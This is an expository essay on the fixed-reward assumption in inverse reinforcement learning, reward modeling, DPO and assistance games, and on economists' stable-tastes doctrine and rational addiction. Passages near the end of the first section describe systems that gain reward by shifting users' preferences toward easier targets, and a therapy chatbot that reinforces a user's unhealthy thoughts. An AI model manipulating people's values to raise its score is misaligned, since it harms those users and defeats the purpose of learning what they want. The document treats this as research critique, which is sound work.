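# The fixed-reward assumption in inverse reinforcement learning and reward modeling

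## How rewards are inferred from choices, and where they are held fixed

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone values from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Reward modeling is a related method that starts from people's judgments about which of two outputs they prefer. It produces a reward model, a function that predicts those judgments, which engineers then use as the reward when they train an AI system.

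Nearly all of these methods assume a fixed reward, meaning that one reward function lies behind all of a person's choices and stays the same both while the data are collected and while the finished system acts. But someone who picks A over B in spring may pick B over A in autumn, when offered the same two options. A model with a fixed reward has to attribute the change to something else, such as the person's beliefs, their circumstances or random error. Economists made a similar assumption when they agreed to treat tastes as stable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call the assumption unrealistic and argue that it can undermine the methods that rely on it. The assumption is easy to miss because most of the formulas make it only by omitting a subscript that would let the reward vary.

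### The Markov decision process and the softmax choice rule

The common framework is the Markov decision process, which describes repeated choice under uncertainty. For example, a commuter might decide each morning whether to cycle to work or take the bus. The *state* is whatever matters about the morning before she decides, such as the weather and whether her bicycle is at home or at the office. Her *actions* are cycling and taking the bus. *Transitions* are the probabilities of each possible state the next morning, given today's state and action. If she cycles to work and it pours at five o'clock, she goes home by bus, and the bicycle is at the office the next morning. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number for how much she values action a in state s, and a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

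Because today's choice affects tomorrow's options, the immediate reward is not the whole worth of an action. The full worth, usually written Q, adds what is likely to follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and choosing well from there on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones.

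A perfectly consistent commuter would take the action with the higher Q every time. Real people don't, so most methods use the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality. Under this rule people choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially in the gap:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The sum in the denominator runs over every available action a′, and the temperature σ sets how noisy the choices are. Suppose that on a dry morning cycling is worth 2 and the bus 1. The commuter then cycles 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The probability that she takes the better option approaches 1 as σ approaches zero, and 1/2 as σ grows without limit.

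Suppose someone logs forty dry mornings with the bicycle at home, twenty in April and twenty in September. She cycles on 18 of the April mornings and 8 of the September ones. The state and the options are the same on all forty mornings, so this is a choice shift. If the probability of cycling were also the same on all forty, a difference at least this large between the two months would occur about 0.2% of the time.

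### Inverse reinforcement learning

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem for Markov decision processes, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They gave two algorithms for the case where the whole policy is known and a third for the more realistic case of a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes *any* behaviour optimal. This ambiguity, which remains a problem today, led them to prefer a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

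The statement of the inverse reinforcement learning problem already treats the reward as fixed, because it indexes behaviour by time but not the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the problem as taking measurements of an actor's "behavior over time" as input and giving "the reward function being optimized" as output.

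Strict optimality also leaves the method with little to do when it meets the commuter. Someone who sometimes cycles and sometimes takes the bus on identical mornings can be optimal only if she is exactly indifferent, which is a poor description of her in April. The versions that followed allowed for noise. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian version of 2007 starts from a prior distribution over reward functions, scores each candidate by how probable it makes the observed choices under the softmax rule, and returns a posterior distribution. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) writes out the step that matters here. With a policy that does not change over time, the probability of a whole trajectory is a product of single choices:

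P(trajectory | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × P(a₃ | s₃, R) × …

Each factor has its own state and action, but all factors share one R, which is the fixed-reward assumption. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this assumption unusually explicit by describing the target as a "fixed but unknown ground truth reward function".

A Bayesian method keeps a spread of possible rewards, but it does not handle changing preferences if it assumes that a single reward function produced all the choices. In the commuter's log, all forty mornings have the same state, so one R gives one probability of cycling, and the best fit is 26 out of 40, or 65%. At a temperature of 1, that is a gap in worth of 0.62. With a flat prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.33 around that figure. Fitting the months separately gives a gap of 2.20 for April and −0.41 for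 September, both more than three standard deviations from the pooled estimate. Ten times as many mornings in the same proportions would shrink the standard deviation to about 0.10, concentrating the posterior around a value that describes the commuter in neither month.

The maximum-entropy version reaches the same point by a different method. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey modeled how taxi drivers choose routes, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each road segment by features such as road type and number of lanes, and added these up along a route. Among all probability distributions over routes whose expected feature totals match the drivers' totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds the least beyond what the data require. This distribution gives each route a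 probability proportional to exp(−w · f), where f is the route's feature totals and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. Fitting adjusts w until the model's expected totals equal the observed ones.

The model holds the reward fixed by using the same weights, w, for every driver, month and year, and by combining data across all of them in the totals. If drivers shunned the motorway one year and favoured it the next, the fitted weights would describe a driver who mildly dislikes motorways. The preferences that Ziebart and colleagues call context-sensitive vary only with context included as a feature.

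Researchers in this tradition have proposed several models of the error term. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists softmax noise over actions, maximum-entropy noise over whole trajectories, and rational behavior with sparse deviations. It treats these models as interchangeable, with each giving a different likelihood. The reward function stays fixed whichever model is used.

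### The same formula in econometrics

Economists had reached this formula earlier. Dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that arose in the 1980s, infers preferences from sequences of choices by people who plan ahead. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two literatures and show that they arrive at the same choice probabilities.

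The econometric derivation starts from the same problem. An optimal policy in a Markov decision process picks one action in each state, yet people in identical recorded states do different things. Economists assume that the record is incomplete. To each action's reward r(s, a) they add a shock ε(a), which the person knows and the analyst does not. The commuter may have slept badly, for example, or have a parcel to carry. She then takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so her choice is random only from the analyst's point of view. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) of scale σ, the probability that she takes a given action is exactly the softmax formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this formula with Daniel McFadden's 1974 multinomial logit model, where the temperature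 is the scale of the taste shocks. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that if the future is given no weight, the model reduces to the ordinary logit model for one-off choices.

So the same formula supports at least three explanations of why the commuter took the bus on a fine morning. In the econometric account, she had a reason that nobody recorded. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, on Rawat and Rust's reading, she made a mistake. The maximum-entropy branch models her as if she valued variety in her own policy for its own sake, because the objective adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Rawat and Rust, who write as economists, find it unclear why anyone should care about such variety.

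A commuter who expects tomorrow's circumstances to affect which option is better places some value on having a choice. With options worth 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the econometric value of facing the choice is log(e² + e¹), about 2.31, while a model that treats noise as error uses the larger value, 2. The same reward function therefore gives different Q values once the future counts, and an analyst who changes the interpretation of the noise will generally infer a different reward from the same recorded choices.

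It also changes what "fixed" can mean. In the econometric model, the commuter's valuation of cycling varies from day to day because it includes the shock, while r and the distribution of the shocks stay constant. But the standard model makes the shocks independent from one day to the next given the recorded state, so they can explain a stray bus ride but can hardly explain a whole month of them. The independence assumption excludes a lasting change of taste. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and attribute it to computational considerations. Methods that let shocks persist remain burdensome to estimate.

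Here too, the fixed-reward assumption enters through the likelihood, which is a product over every individual and every period with the same parameter vector θ in every term. The standard form therefore holds the reward constant across people as well as across time. Economists use this assumption to predict how people would respond to a change in policy. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom varied it. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the high tax and then computed what those drivers would do under lower taxes. The calculation assumes both that preferences stayed the same during the sample and that cutting the tax would not change them.

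### Reward models trained on comparisons

Demonstrations are no use when people cannot perform the task themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human judgements instead. While a program learned to play Atari games or control a simulated robot, contractors watched pairs of short clips of its behaviour and said which they preferred. A neural network learned a reward function from their answers, and the program trained on that function, producing new behaviour for the contractors to compare. The method nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks with 700 comparisons. It also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

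The link between reward and judgment is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the softmax rule with two options:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

For clips, r is the sum of the rewards along the clip. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a gap of 1 again means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring clip is preferred. Training chooses r to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

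In the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, the fixed-reward assumption enters through the database of comparisons. Each entry holds two clips and a label for which one the person preferred, but doesn't record who the person was or when they chose. The loss is an unweighted sum over all entries collected so far. Christiano and colleagues compare their scores to Elo ratings in chess, which is only partly apt, because chess federations revise Elo ratings after every event as players get better and worse, while the reward model gives each clip a single permanent rating.

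Christiano and colleagues say that their reward function "may be non-stationary", meaning that their estimate of the reward changes as comparisons accumulate. They chose training algorithms that tolerate this, but they do not model change in the contractor's own standard. When human labels did worse than artificial ones on some Atari games, their explanations were labelling errors, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling. Their model allows for error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability of any judgment never exceeds 95%.

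"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. This happened because the program, as it improved, reached situations that the early clips had never shown. The paper concludes that feedback must continue throughout training. This is sound advice, but it means that the clips people judge late in training depend on what the system learned from their earlier judgments. If watching the system changes a person's standard, the changed judgments are pooled with the earlier ones, with no record of when each was made.

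When developers applied the method to language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, written answers replaced the clips and the prompt, the text the model responds to, replaced the state. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples. They then have it produce pairs of answers to prompts, collect people's choices between them, and fit a reward model r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Finally, they train the language model to score highly under the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The choices form "a static dataset of comparisons", all assumed to come from the same hidden reward function r\*.

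*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states that under Bradley-Terry, if people prefer one answer more than half the time, its hidden reward must be the higher of the two. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one in spring, and 70% prefer the gentle one in autumn. No single r\* can satisfy both. Pooling the two seasons in equal numbers gives an even split, for which the best-fitting reward gap is zero. The reward model then treats the two answers as equivalent, even though raters had a clear preference in each season.

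### Direct preference optimization, and what current training keeps

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. Their derivation is short. Write π for the language model under training, π_ref for the model it started from, and β for the strength of the penalty on straying. For any reward function r, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

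where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Turn the equation round and the reward appears in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing the constant Z takes a great deal of computation. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels. This leaves a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning. Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly.

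Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model but still assumes a fixed reward. Its derivation substitutes the policy into the same Bradley-Terry formula, with the same r\* and the same static dataset. If anything, the result is less forgiving of errors in the reward, because the policy depends on the reward exponentially. With β at 0.5, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by e², about 7.4, relative to the starting model. A developer who learns that preferences have changed must also retrain the language model itself, because there is no separate reward model to refit.

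Few people would now run the 2017 or 2023 recipe unaltered, but recent papers still open with the same equation. *FestDPO* (2026), which adapts direct preference optimization to generators that produce their output in a few steps, aims at the latent reward that "governs the preference outcomes". *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* examines when the two training methods agree, and assumes a "latent true reward function representing human preferences". Since 2017, the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop have become optional, but the likelihood still relies on the Bradley-Terry link and a hidden reward r\* with no time index. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the model is best read as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". A user cannot tell from the equation how far that approximation holds.

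### Assistance games

In the methods so far, a system learns first and acts afterwards, or alternates between the two. An assistance game combines learning and acting in one problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the version that most later work follows, in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. The human's reward function sets that payoff, and only the human knows its parameters, θ. The robot must infer θ from the human's actions while it is already helping. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to watch and ask. Christiano and colleagues present their method as a special case in which the human can only state preferences.

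This method is more explicit than any other about holding the reward fixed. Its definition calls θ "static reward parameters". The game begins with a single random draw of the initial world state and θ together. After every round, a transition function produces the next world state from the current one and the two players' actions. θ is neither an input nor an output of that function, so neither player can change it.

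Holding θ fixed makes the game easier to solve. Problems in which two actors hold different private information are, in general, extremely hard, because a planner must track each actor's whole history. Here the human's private information amounts to one observation of θ at the start. This lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a problem with a single planner and prove that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. If θ could change during the game, the human would receive new private information in every round, and the proof would not hold as written.

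Their own example shows the harm that wrongly assuming a fixed reward can do. A human and a robot make office supplies, and the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot watches the human make two items, then acts alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A robot that has correctly learned θ = 0.6 makes 90 paperclips, worth 54 to the human. Suppose θ has fallen to 0.4 by the time the robot acts. The 90 paperclips are then worth only 36, which makes them the worst of the three options, since 90 staples would have been worth 54 and the mixed batch 50.

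Later work has greatly enlarged the set of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments had around ten possible values of θ or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. It still draws the reward parameters only once, at the start, together with the initial state. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the same convention.

### Three claims inside the word "fixed"

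People who defend or attack the fixed-reward assumption often mean different things by it. It can mean that rewards stay the same over time, so the commuter values cycling in September as she did in April. It can mean that they stay the same across contexts, so she weighs effort against fares in the same way on holiday, in another city, or when filling in a survey for her employer. It can also mean that they don't depend on the learner, so if a travel app studies her habits and starts recommending routes, she likes cycling as much as she would have without the app.

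A reward can change over time without being influenced by the learner, and a reward that has been constant for years can still change under the learner's influence. The commuter may come to dislike cycling as her knees age, whether or not she uses the app, which violates constancy over time but not independence from the learner. Or her tastes may have held steady through ten years of records, all from before the app existed, and then change within a month of daily nudging. A long stable record is therefore good evidence of constancy over the period it covers, but weak evidence of independence from a learner that was not yet present.

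Whether a reward is constant across contexts depends on what the modeller counts as context. A reward function takes the state as an argument, so if the state includes the weather, cycling can be worth less in the rain without violating the assumption. The assumption fails when something outside the state description changes the reward. For a language model, the prompt serves as the state. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the resulting policy. Developers therefore don't need to assume that people value answers about cooking and answers about grief on a common scale. They must still assume that the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt is the same whoever is judging, and for whatever purpose, unless the prompt mentions the judge or the purpose.

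| Method | Constant over time | Constant across contexts | Unaffected by the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning from recorded behaviour | Yes, for the length of the record | Only when someone reuses the reward in a new environment | Not for the fit; yes once a system acts on the result around the same people |
| Dynamic discrete choice | Yes, for the length of the sample | Yes, when forecasting behaviour under new conditions | Not for the fit; the policy under study must leave tastes alone |
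| Reward model with comparisons gathered during training | Yes | Yes, from short clips to whole tasks | Yes, already during the fit |
| Direct preference optimization on stored comparisons | Yes, from labelling through to use | Yes, for everything the prompt leaves out | Not for the fit; yes in use |
| Assistance game | Yes | Yes | Yes, at every step |

The methods differ most in the right-hand column. An observer who studies old taxi traces cannot have influenced the drivers, but a system that gathers judgments on its own output can influence the people judging it, and a system that learns about its user while helping can influence that user in every round. Carroll and colleagues formalize this contrast with a decision process whose transition function takes the person's reward parameters, θ, as an input and returns a new θ, so the system's actions can change θ as well as the state of the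 world. A standard Markov decision process is the special case in which θ has only one possible value.

The sum of rewards over time is an incomplete objective if a person's reward can change, because it does not specify whether to score each step by the person as they were at the start or as they are at that step. The training method determines which is used, without anyone deciding it. A recommender system trained on clicks scores each step by the user's reactions at that step, even if the system has changed the user's tastes. A reward model that developers fit once and then optimize scores every step by the person as they were when the labels were collected. If the reward is fixed, these two objectives are the same. If it changes, Carroll and colleagues argue, the click-trained system can score higher by shifting users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, while the frozen reward model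 can hold people to views they would otherwise have outgrown.

### When the assumption does no harm

The fixed-reward assumption is reasonable in some settings, and the 2017 experiments are close to an ideal case. The clips lasted one to two seconds. Contractors read a task description of a sentence or two, answered the average query in three to five seconds, and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on a whole experiment. They judged the clips by the goal in the instructions, not by what they personally wanted. On one task Christiano and colleagues told them to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and the human labels then worked better than the artificial ones. A contractor may get tired or careless over five hours, which is a reason to check the labels, but there is little reason to ask whether the contractor's values have changed.

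In some activities, such as tennis and chess, the rules fix the reward. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis in which the analysts set the server's reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Because the reward was set in advance, they could use the choice of serve to estimate what players believed about their chances.

Route choice is an intermediate case for the fixed-reward assumption. Rawat and Rust report that the Pittsburgh taxi model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths it had not seen, and that Google Maps fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%. Drivers' tastes surely vary over the years and from one driver to the next, but an average of them was evidently good enough for predicting next week's routes from this year's trips. The same weights would be a less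 reliable measure of what drivers want after years of following the recommendations, because the trips in the data would then partly reflect those recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues' example of a therapy chatbot is at the far end, because the task is long, the goal is unsettled, and the system talks to the person whose evaluations define success. Its developers learn a personal reward model for a user, Charlie, from his preferences when he arrives, then train the chatbot to score well on it over long simulated conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot earns reward by encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them later. Successful therapy would also change how Charlie judges his own thoughts, and his reward model cannot represent that change.

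## Why economists treat tastes as stable, and what carries over

If a commuter cycled in April and took the bus in September, an economist could say that her tastes changed, or that the bus fare fell, a new job left her with less time, or she lost fitness over the summer and now finds the ride exhausting. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should never settle for a change of taste as the explanation. Their title is the Latin proverb that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take it to mean that argument must stop once a disagreement turns out to be about what someone likes, but Stigler and Becker took it to mean that tastes are beyond dispute for the same reason the Rocky Mountains are: they "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men."

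Stigler and Becker treat tastes as stable for a methodological reason. If economists can answer "her tastes changed", they can stop there and leave the problem to psychologists. Ruling out that answer makes them keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes, including prices that no shop displays. Stigler and Becker say the choice between the two approaches depends on which gives more useful results. They also say that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and admit that anyone could list a dozen phenomena it cannot yet explain. They support it by applying it to addiction, habit, advertising and fashion, which people commonly attribute to changing tastes.

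The claim is only that treating tastes as stable is useful for explaining and forecasting what people buy.

### Commodities, skill and hidden prices

In ordinary consumer theory, people value the goods they buy. Stigler and Becker have households value "commodities" instead, which they make for themselves out of goods, time and skill. A concert ticket is worth little to someone with no free evening and no ear for music. What the household wants is the enjoyment it can produce with all three. It maximizes a utility function U(Z₁, Z₂, …) over commodities, and makes each one according to a production function:

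Z = f(X, t, S, Y)

Here X stands for goods from the market, t for the household's own time, S for skill and other human capital, and Y for anything else that matters. Nobody sells Z, so it has no market price, but it has a *shadow price*, which is the money and time the household must give up to make one more unit. The shadow price changes whenever wages, market prices or skills do, while U stays fixed. People consume more of a commodity when its shadow price falls.

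Their first example is music. Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker account for the same pattern with constant tastes. Listening produces appreciation now, and it also builds skill that makes later listening more productive. They call this accumulated skill consumption capital. With w for the value of an hour, MP for the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and F for the value of the future time that today's listening saves, the shadow price of a unit of appreciation is

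π = w/MP − F

Suppose an hour is worth $20 to a woman who has recently started going to concerts. An hour gives her one unit of music appreciation and practice that will save her $4 of time later, so the unit costs her $16. Many years later, an hour gives her two units, so each takes $10 of time. She has fewer years left to use any added skill, so the future saving per unit has fallen to $1, and a unit costs her $9. She consumes more appreciation because it is cheaper, and her utility function has not changed.

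This account makes predictions that the explanation "her taste grew" does not. She may well spend *fewer* hours on music as she gets better at it. If skill doubles what an hour produces, her hours rise only if she more than doubles her consumption of appreciation, which requires demand that increases sharply when appreciation takes less time to produce. The account also predicts that people put extra time into music when young, because they then have the most years left to use the skill.

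For heroin, the future term raises the shadow price instead of lowering it, because consuming the commodity, "euphoria", uses up the capacity to produce it. As the price rises, the user consumes less euphoria, but each dose also yields less, so heroin use can rise while euphoria falls. If a dose comes to produce half as much euphoria and the user cuts back on euphoria by a quarter, he takes 50% more heroin. His heroin use rises because his demand for euphoria barely responds to its price. Stigler and Becker therefore treat unresponsive demand as the cause of addiction, whereas in the usual account it is the result. They infer that taxing harmfully addictive goods or imprisoning dealers mostly takes resources from addicts and does little to reduce consumption.

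They add that a user who correctly foresaw all the consequences would be worse off if someone stopped him. That follows from the model, but it depends much more on the assumption of stable tastes than the forecast about taxes does. The forecast only has to get the relation between price and quantity right, whereas the welfare claim holds only if the person who started using heroin and the person now dependent on it judge the outcome by the same standard.

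Stigler and Becker treat habit similarly. Shopping around takes effort, so a sensible buyer searches once and then returns to the same seller for a while, even as that seller's price drifts above the best available. In their model, the number of purchases between searches is approximately √(2C/δp), where C is the cost of a search, p the price, and δ the rate of drift per purchase. With a $5 search, a $10 item and a drift of 1% per purchase, the buyer searches at every tenth purchase. An observer who saw the nine habitual purchases in between might conclude that she had grown fond of the shop. Stigler and Becker also explain why older people are more conservative: their skills suit the old conditions, and they have fewer years to benefit from learning new ones. They attribute changes in fashion to a lasting desire for social distinction, which clothes stop providing once other people copy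 them.

### Advertising as a change in price

Advertising is the hardest of the four cases for them, because here somebody is deliberately trying to change what people want. John Kenneth Galbraith, the best-known proponent of that view, wrote in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that the central function of modern advertising is "to create desires". Stigler and Becker answer that it is "neither necessary nor useful" to say so. Let x be the amount of a firm's product that a household uses, A the advertising that reaches it, E the household's education and other human capital, and y other influences such as rival advertising. The household then produces

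Z = g(A, E, y) × x

and g rises with A, though by less and less. If the product's price is pₓ, the shadow price of the commodity is

π = pₓ / g

For example, people may wear a brand of jewellery for prestige. If a piece costs $100 and g, the units of prestige a household gets from each piece, is 1, then a unit of prestige costs $100. If a campaign raises g to 1.25, a unit costs $80 and the household buys more prestige. Alternatively, the firm can raise the price of a piece to $125, which keeps the cost of a unit at $100. In both cases, g rises because the household believes, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more prestige from each piece.

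Under this reformulation, a firm keeps buying advertising until π × X × g′ equals the cost of one more unit of it, where X is the firm's total output and g′ is the gain in g from that unit. This gives firms a reason to advertise that they lack in the textbook model of perfect competition, where customers know everything and all products are alike. That reason can grow stronger as competition in the commodity market increases, though Stigler and Becker concede in a footnote that this may not hold if competition also makes it harder for a firm to stand out.

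The model leaves out what the household actually receives. Suppose a tonic delivers 1 unit of health per bottle, but an advertisement persuades people that it delivers 1.25. The model then calculates the household's utility from 1.25 units per bottle. Purchases, prices and utility would be the same if the advertisement were honest and the tonic really delivered 1.25. The equations have no term for true output and no later period in which the household discovers it. This hardly matters for forecasting sales, because people buy on what they believe. But true output is the main thing one would want to know when judging whether the campaign did the household any good, and any score based on perceived outcomes also omits it.

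Sales figures also seem unable to refute the claim that tastes stayed the same. A multiplier on how much the household *values* each piece would appear in the equation where g does and predict the same purchases. Stigler and Becker insist that their version is more than a change of language. Their results about competition are real, but they come from allowing advertising to raise what a customer will pay for a product, and Galbraith could allow that too.

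### Rational addiction

Eleven years later Becker returned to addiction with Kevin Murphy. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, put the stock of past consumption directly into the utility function:

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]

Here c is the addictive good, y is everything else the person consumes, and S, the consumption capital, grows each time the person consumes c and decays at a rate δ. A heavy smoker wants the next cigarette more than an occasional smoker does, but both have the same function u. They differ in S, which is one of its arguments. In Markov decision process terms, the smoking history is part of the state.

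Becker and Murphy's smoker looks ahead. He counts the full price of a cigarette, meaning the price in the shop plus the money value of what it will do to his later utility and earnings. They call him potentially addicted if smoking more now leads him to smoke more later. In the version they solve, this happens when

(i + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

A smoker is potentially addicted when (i + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS. Here α_cS measures how much past smoking increases the appeal of the next cigarette, and −α_SS measures how steeply the burden of past smoking rises as its stock grows. The smoker discounts the future at rate i, and the stock decays at rate δ. Suppose α_cS = 1, −α_SS = 0.8 and δ = 0.3. For a patient smoker with i = 0.05, the left side is 0.65, which is below 0.8, so he is not potentially addicted. If he were less patient, with i = 0.25, the left side would be 0.85 and he would be potentially addicted.

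If the inequality holds strongly enough, the person's consumption has an unstable steady state. From slightly below it, consumption falls to zero over time, and from slightly above it, consumption rises to a high, stable level. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why most people consume either very little or a substantial amount of cigarettes or cocaine, why strong addictions end abruptly, and how a divorce or job loss can start one.

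In 1977 Stigler and Becker wrote that a consistent application of stable preferences implies no time preference, or impatience, at all, and that they knew of no significant behaviour that time preference had helped explain. By 1988 the economic account of addiction used differences in time preference to help explain why one person becomes addicted and another does not. This change kept the convention that tastes stay constant over time but weakened the convention that they are much the same in everybody.

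### The milk study

The model's distinctive prediction is that the future affects the present. Someone who is merely a creature of habit responds to what he smoked last year, while a rational addict also responds to what he expects cigarettes to cost next year. In its simplest form, the standard test fits an equation that includes consumption on both sides of the present:

c(t) = a₀ + a₁ × c(t − 1) + a₂ × p(t) + a₃ × c(t + 1)

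A positive a₁ counts as reinforcement and a positive a₃ as foresight. The equation had already performed reasonably well on cigarettes when Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to milk, eggs and oranges, which nobody is addicted to, in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*. They used annual Canadian data on consumption per head and inflation-adjusted prices for these goods and for cigarettes, in series that begin between 1960 and 1968. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

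Auld and Grootendorst then simulated consumers who were not addicted and responded only to the current price, although prices and random influences on demand both persisted from one year to the next. The equation's estimates still tended to indicate rational addiction. False positives were likely when consumption was strongly correlated from year to year, when demand caused even a small part of the variation in prices, and under some common statistical techniques and restrictions.

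The first of these can happen in a simple model without prices, where each year's consumption is 0.9 times last year's plus a random shock. The best linear estimate of this year's consumption from last year's and next year's gives each a weight of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.50. The coefficient on next year's consumption is large and positive even though nobody has looked ahead, because this year's consumption helps to produce next year's. Economists try to avoid this problem by replacing actual past and future consumption with the amounts that prices would predict, but in Auld and Grootendorst's simulations the results depended heavily on how one did this.

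The theory has defenders, who blame the equation. Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, point out that the equation is only a condition that the rational addict's plan must satisfy. Infinitely many consumption paths satisfy it, they add in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (2021), and all but one of them explode. They took the one stable path, which relates consumption to last year's consumption and to past, current and future prices, and fitted it to the same Canadian data. In the 2020 version, foresight appears as a coefficient on next year's price that differs from zero (standard errors in brackets):

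| Good | Last year's consumption | This year's price | Next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 (0.100) | −0.093 (0.045) | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 (0.160) | −0.478 (0.175) | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 (0.088) | −0.087 (0.052) | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 (0.134) | −0.634 (0.142) | 0.136 (0.120) |

Only cigarettes pass the test, and Dragone and Raggi conclude that the paradox came from using the wrong equation. Their method also did well on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The evidence against milk being addictive is weaker than their "No" suggests. The coefficient on next year's price is larger for milk than for cigarettes, and milk fails the test because its standard error is eleven times as large. The stronger reason to doubt the milk coefficient is its sign, which implies that Canadians stock up on milk a year before a price rise. Persistence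 is nearly the same for all four goods, so last year's consumption barely helps to distinguish an addictive good from a non-addictive one.

A better test uses an event people can foresee. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi called the earlier support for the theory very fragile and looked at cigarette tax increases that American states had enacted but not yet brought into force. In monthly data, consumption fell when the increases were announced. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but not that they have the stable and consistent preferences Becker and Murphy assumed. A smoker who cares too much about today, and will regret it tomorrow, can also respond to news of a tax. *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency* (2020) explains that estimates of the standard equation cannot be used to distinguish such a smoker from a consistent planner.

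### What the critics add

Stigler and Becker's best argument is that if we can freely assume that tastes change, we can explain any behaviour. Whether people buy more or less of a product after its price rises, we can say their tastes changed. Changes in taste come with "endless degrees of freedom", while an explanation based on prices has to fit the rule that people buy less of a product when its price rises. Anyone who proposes to let a reward function drift should have an answer to this argument.

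Hidden capital also gives the analyst degrees of freedom. There is no direct measure of music capital or euphoric capital, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, household production functions are very difficult to determine. Stigler and Becker say that they have partly translated unstable tastes into variables in those functions. The translation constrains the analyst only if somebody measures the skill, time or price separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. In the milk study, the addictive stock was inferred from consumption alone, so ordinary milk drinking could count as addiction under the theory.

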